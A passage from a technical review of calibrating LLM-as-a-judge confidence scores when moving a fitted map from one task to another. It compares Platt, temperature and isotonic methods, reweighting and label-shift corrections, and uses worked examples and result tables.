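| Temperature | 16, target | 0.243 | −0.171 | 0.09 | −0.155 | 0.05 |
| Platt | 16, target | 0.278 | −0.136 | 0.12 | −0.102 | 0.11 |

Beta calibration is a three-parameter relative of Platt scaling. The experiment did not include histogram binning.

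Platt scaling and isotonic regression each made the scores worse in about a third of the transfers. The 95% intervals for both harm rates are wide, from 0.18 to nearly 0.5, because the 448 transfers reuse the same 64 combinations of judge and task. A map fitted on the target task doesn't depend on a source task, so its harm rate is a share of those 64 combinations. Temperature scaling fitted on the target had a harm rate of 0.09, which means it made the scores worse in six of the 64.

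Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25 on any task and needs no labels. Only temperature scaling fitted on the target task did better, and only by 0.007. These judges often state numbers near 0 or 1 and are often wrong, so most of the gain from temperature scaling comes from moving their scores towards 50%. This correction helps on almost any task where the judge is badly overconfident. For example, Afrin and Shihab replace a stated 1 with 0.999999, which has log-odds of 13.8. A temperature of 10 turns it into 0.80, and a temperature of 50 turns it into 0.57.

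### What a map carries to the next task

Platt scaling and isotonic regression estimate P(correct | score) on the source task. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with a given score is correct are

π / (1 − π) × P(score | correct) / P(score | wrong),

where π is the base rate. Both factors can change with the task.

Suppose a judge gives a score of 0.9 to 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. On a source task where 70% of the answers are correct, an answer with that score is right 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12) = 82% of the time. On a target task where 30% are correct, it is right 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28) = 46% of the time, but the map fitted on the source task still returns 0.82. This happens even though the judge is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones on both tasks. If the judge is also worse on the target task, for example because it judges code less well than arithmetic,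 the 80% and 40% rates change too, and correcting the base rate is not enough to fix the map.

One in five of the Platt curves fitted on a source task had a slope below 0.01, so those curves gave every answer practically the same confidence, equal to the accuracy on the source task. If accuracy is 0.9 on the source task and 0.4 on the target task, such a curve has an expected Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6 + (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.49 on the target, almost twice the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

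A stored base rate can also change which answers a company accepts. Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt curves on all tasks but one and accepted answers on the remaining task when the corrected score was at least 0.5. The share accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728, with each rejected answer costing 0.5. An accepted wrong answer must cost more than 1 to produce an average of 0.728, because at a cost of 1 the average could not exceed 0.685 (0.315 from rejected answers plus 0.37 from accepted ones).

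### Why the accuracy gap is a poor warning

If a judge's answers were 70% correct on one task and 40% correct on another, a developer might expect a map fitted on the first task to fail on the second. Afrin and Shihab work out how much one can conclude from this accuracy gap. Let π_s and π_t be the accuracies on the source and target tasks, and μ_s and μ_t the map's average outputs on each.

1. The calibration error on the target is at least |π_t − μ_t|, by the argument used earlier for temperatures that cannot go below 50%.
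2. The difference π_t − μ_t equals (π_t − π_s) + (π_s − μ_s) + (μ_s − μ_t).
3. The absolute value of a sum is at least the absolute value of its first term minus those of the others, so the calibration error is at least |π_t − π_s| − |π_s − μ_s| − |μ_t − μ_s|.

If the map's average output equals the accuracy on the source task, the middle term is zero, and the target error is at least the accuracy gap minus the change in average output. For example, if accuracy falls from 0.70 on the source to 0.40 on the target while the average output falls from 0.70 to 0.65, the target error is at least 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

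A large gap is therefore proof of failure only if the average output has not moved with it, and a small gap is not proof either way. Targets A and B below follow Afrin and Shihab's proof, and C and D extend it to a gap above zero. The map returns 0.25 or 0.75 and is calibrated on the source.

| Task | Correct at 0.25 | Correct at 0.75 | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
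| Source | 25 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 0.50 | | 0 |
| Target A | 25 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Target B | 75 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Target C | 10 of 40 | 120 of 160 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Target D | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Targets A and B have the same accuracy and the same scores, but in B the good answers get the low scores. C is easier than the source and the judge's scores are correspondingly higher, so the map stays calibrated. In D, the scores are the same as on the source, and every output of the map is 15 points too low.

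In the experiment, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score from Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. On the Llama answers it was 0.09. These correlations are weak partly because each accuracy was estimated from 16 labels, so the difference between two estimates has a standard error of up to 0.18. Using all the labels, including those in the test set, gave a correlation of 0.44. Afrin and Shihab attribute the whole increase to the labels shared with the test set, but using more labels also made the gap less noisy, so the true correlation could lie between 0.25 and 0.44.

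The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the same 16 target labels was more useful. It predicted the corrected Brier score on both sets of answers, even after allowing for the accuracy gap.

### A certificate that needs thousands of labels

The lower bound can be turned into a test that rejects a bad map. Each average in it is only an estimate, so the test has to allow for sampling error. With n labelled answers per task and K candidate maps, Hoeffding's inequality keeps all the averages within

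ε = √( ln(4(K + 1)/δ) / (2n) )

of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. The test subtracts six of these margins, four for the source and two for the target, when both tasks have n labels. It rejects the map if what remains is still above the tolerated calibration error.

With 16 labels per task, six maps and δ = 0.05, the margins add up to 2.7. An accuracy gap can never exceed 1, so the test could not reject anything. With 1,024 labels per task, the margins add up to 0.33, so at a tolerance of 0.10 the estimated accuracy gap has to exceed the other two terms by 0.43 for the test to reject. On artificial populations built from the real scores, where the true errors were known, the test caught only 13% of the bad maps with 1,024 labels per task. Its bound held in every repetition, so the test was far more conservative than its 95% guarantee requires.

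Much of this loss comes from estimating indirectly, through the source. Anyone with target labels can estimate π_t − μ_t directly by averaging the outcome minus the map's output over the labelled answers. For six maps and 1,024 target labels, the same inequality then requires a margin of only 0.10.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses this direct average with an ordinary significance test, which is even less cautious. Landesberg and Narayan wanted to replace expensive quality scores from GPT-5 with cheap ones from GPT-4.1-nano, on nearly 5,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They fitted an isotonic map on the answers of one system, Llama 3.3 70B, and checked it on four others. The map passed on three, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed on the fourth, which gave confusing answers on purpose, because its outputs were 0.31 too high on average.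 All five systems received the same prompts, so a map can fail when only the style of the answers changes.

They recommend 50 to 200 labels for each new system. If the map is off by the same amount at every score, the average of 200 labels has a standard error of at most 0.035, which is small enough to detect most errors of ten points. The standard error can be larger if the size or direction of the map's error varies with the score. The check can still pass a map that is wrong at individual scores but right on average, as it would for target B, where the average difference is zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the check within each tenth of the score range, which would detect the errors on B but needs more labels.

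### When reweighting works

Sometimes a developer can adapt a map without target labels. The earlier model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and gets 90% of history questions and 70% of chemistry questions right. On an equal mixture of the two, the correct map output is 0.80. If the target has nine history questions for every chemistry question, the correct output is 0.88, even though the model's accuracy in each subject is unchanged.

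Importance weighting finds this value from the source labels. Each source answer gets the weight

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x),

where x is everything the judge sees. History questions get a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and chemistry questions 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The weighted accuracy is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.88.

The same weights work for any map and any average loss, under three conditions. P(correct | x) must be the same on both tasks, an assumption called covariate shift. Every kind of question in the target must also occur in the source, since weights can't make up for, say, history questions missing from the source. And the weights must be known or estimated well. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that under these conditions, with enough labels, weighted calibration works for any data distribution, whether the weights are known or a developer can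 estimate them with increasing accuracy.

A correction is needed even in this favourable case. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, fitted an isotonic map to a simulated classifier and changed only the mix of inputs. On the target, nearly 100% of cases with an output between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive, and the source-fitted map was worse than no map. Weighting with the true ratios brought the map close to calibration. They warn that the estimate becomes unstable when the tasks differ a lot, because a few source examples then carry most of the weight.

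Afrin and Shihab estimated the weights from the words in the questions, but the reweighted Platt curve was no better than the plain one. Both had a Brier score of 0.362. A program could tell source questions from target questions almost perfectly, so the tasks hardly overlapped. All the source questions looked equally unlike the target and received almost equal weights. When Afrin and Shihab created an artificial shift with enough overlap, the same code lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as using the true weights. The code therefore worked, but reweighting could not help on the real tasks because arithmetic problems, for example, are too unlike summaries.

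### Why unlabelled answers are not enough

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a target task without labels or assumptions. In their example, every answer on a new task has the same input and score, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are correct. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method has to return the same confidence, which is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

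Different assumptions can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Suppose half of the source answers are correct, and the judge gives a high score to 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. High-scored answers are then correct 80% of the time, and low-scored answers are correct 20% of the time. On the target, 65% of the scores are high.

| Assumption about the target | Estimated accuracy | Output for a high score |
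|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at each score is unchanged | 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Scores of correct and of wrong answers are unchanged | 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 | 0.75 × 0.8 / 0.65 = 0.92 |

The first row is a case of covariate shift, and the second is label shift, because only the base rate changes. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlabelled target data determine the accuracy only if the assumptions about the change leave a single possible value of P(correct | x), and that no method can be right under both kinds of shift.

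The new-base-rate method in the results table assumes label shift. It starts with an estimate of the target's base rate, adjusts the odds of every answer to match, takes the average adjusted probability as the new estimate and repeats. In a simulation where only the base rate changed, this lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. On the real tasks, it was the only map that made the Brier score worse on average. The judges' scores for correct and wrong answers evidently changed along with the base rate, and 16 unlabelled scores are very few to estimate that rate from.

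### Noise from 24 labels or a change of task?

A Platt curve fitted on 24 answers would make mistakes even on its own task. Comparing it with a curve fitted on 16 target labels helps separate this noise from the effect of moving the map. The target-fitted curve has the same form and fewer labels, so noise should affect it more. Yet its Brier score is 0.278, compared with 0.362 for the source-fitted curve, and its harm rate is 0.12 instead of 0.34. The change of task therefore accounts for at least the 0.084 difference in Brier score.

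For temperature scaling, the same comparison gives 0.243 against 0.267. The headline drop in harm rate, from 0.34 for Platt scaling on source labels to 0.09 for temperature scaling on target labels, thus combines a change of method with a change of labels. Most of the improvement comes from dropping the intercept, because temperature scaling on source labels has a harm rate of 0.13.

Noise shows in the logarithmic penalty, which is very large for confident errors. When fitted to target-task labels, Platt scaling lowered the penalty by 2.32 and temperature scaling lowered it by 3.90. If all 16 labelled answers are correct, a Platt curve fitted to plain labels returns almost exactly 1, so a single later error adds a very large penalty. Platt's softened targets would have limited the output to 17/18, or about 0.94.

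Afrin and Shihab also repeated the analysis with ten random divisions of the questions. The average change in Brier score stayed between −0.060 and −0.019 for source-fitted Platt scaling, and between −0.168 and −0.125 for source-fitted temperature scaling. These ranges don't overlap, so a lucky division can't explain the ranking of the two maps. But each division had only 24 labels for fitting, so these tests can't show how a Platt curve fitted on a thousand source labels would do. The maps moved between GSM8K and GSMHard failed even though they were fitted on hundreds or thousands of labels.

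Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, report a more favourable case. They estimated five open models' confidence in their own answers, corrected it with a Platt curve and had another model rewrite the answers with suitable words such as "probably". They fitted each curve on 30% of MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 or TruthfulQA. On average over the models, every curve lowered the calibration error on both of the other datasets, by 12% to 62%. A curve from TruthfulQA sometimes helped more on MMLU than MMLU's own. They explain that a curve can transfer when the model errs in the same direction on both tasks, as overconfident models often do. However, these reductions are relative to the uncorrected confidence, and a transferred curve may still be well off on the new task.

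With more target labels, Platt scaling becomes a better choice. Pinocchio, the separate estimator that Hayes and colleagues trained, is also a kind of judge. They retrained it four times, each time leaving out one group of subjects and testing it on that group. Its ECE on the left-out subjects was 0.271. Fitting a map on about 100 labels from those subjects lowered the ECE to 0.050 with Platt scaling and 0.080 with isotonic regression. The AUROC was lower on left-out subjects, and neither map restored it.

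### Doubtful labels and stronger judges

The labels for two of the eight tasks, summarization and TruthfulQA, are unreliable. A summary counted as correct if enough of its wording matched a reference, but 65% of the summaries fell in a borderline range, where a small Qwen model decided. The same model had written the first set of answers, so it was judging its own output. When the experimenters marked every borderline summary as wrong instead, only 32.5% of the labels stayed the same, which implies that the Qwen model had accepted nearly all the borderline summaries. For TruthfulQA, 25% of the answers were borderline, and 80% of the labels stayed the same after this change. Leaving out both tasks hardly changed the correlation with the accuracy gap (0.29). Afrin and Shihab do not report the harm rates without these two tasks.

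Gemma-2-2B gave no usable number for 21% of the answers and Phi-3-mini gave none for 14%. Each missing score counted as 0.5. Excluding the answers without scores left the harm rate of target-fitted temperature scaling at 0.09.

The small test sets make individual results unreliable. If the squared error on one answer rises from 0 to 1, the Brier score of a 24-answer test rises by 0.042, nearly as much as the average gain from source-fitted Platt scaling. The harm rate also counts a tiny loss the same as a large one, so some of the recorded harm and success must be due to chance.

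Larger judges can be overconfident too, as *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found with 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. When *ConfidenceBench* (2026) had models state confidence in their own multiple-choice answers, Brier scores ranged widely, from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

In Afrin and Shihab's own tests, better judges gained less from a borrowed map and lost more:

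| Judges | Uncorrected Brier score | Platt, 24 source labels | Platt, 16 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.278 |
| Four with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

For the four newer open judges, the source-fitted curve made scores worse in 55% of the transfers. A bad judge's scores are so far off that even a curve with the wrong base rate can improve them, but a good judge's scores are easier to make worse. With 16 target labels, Platt scaling improved Claude's scores on all eight tasks. These results are weaker evidence than those from the open models because they come from a single judge and only 24 test answers per task.
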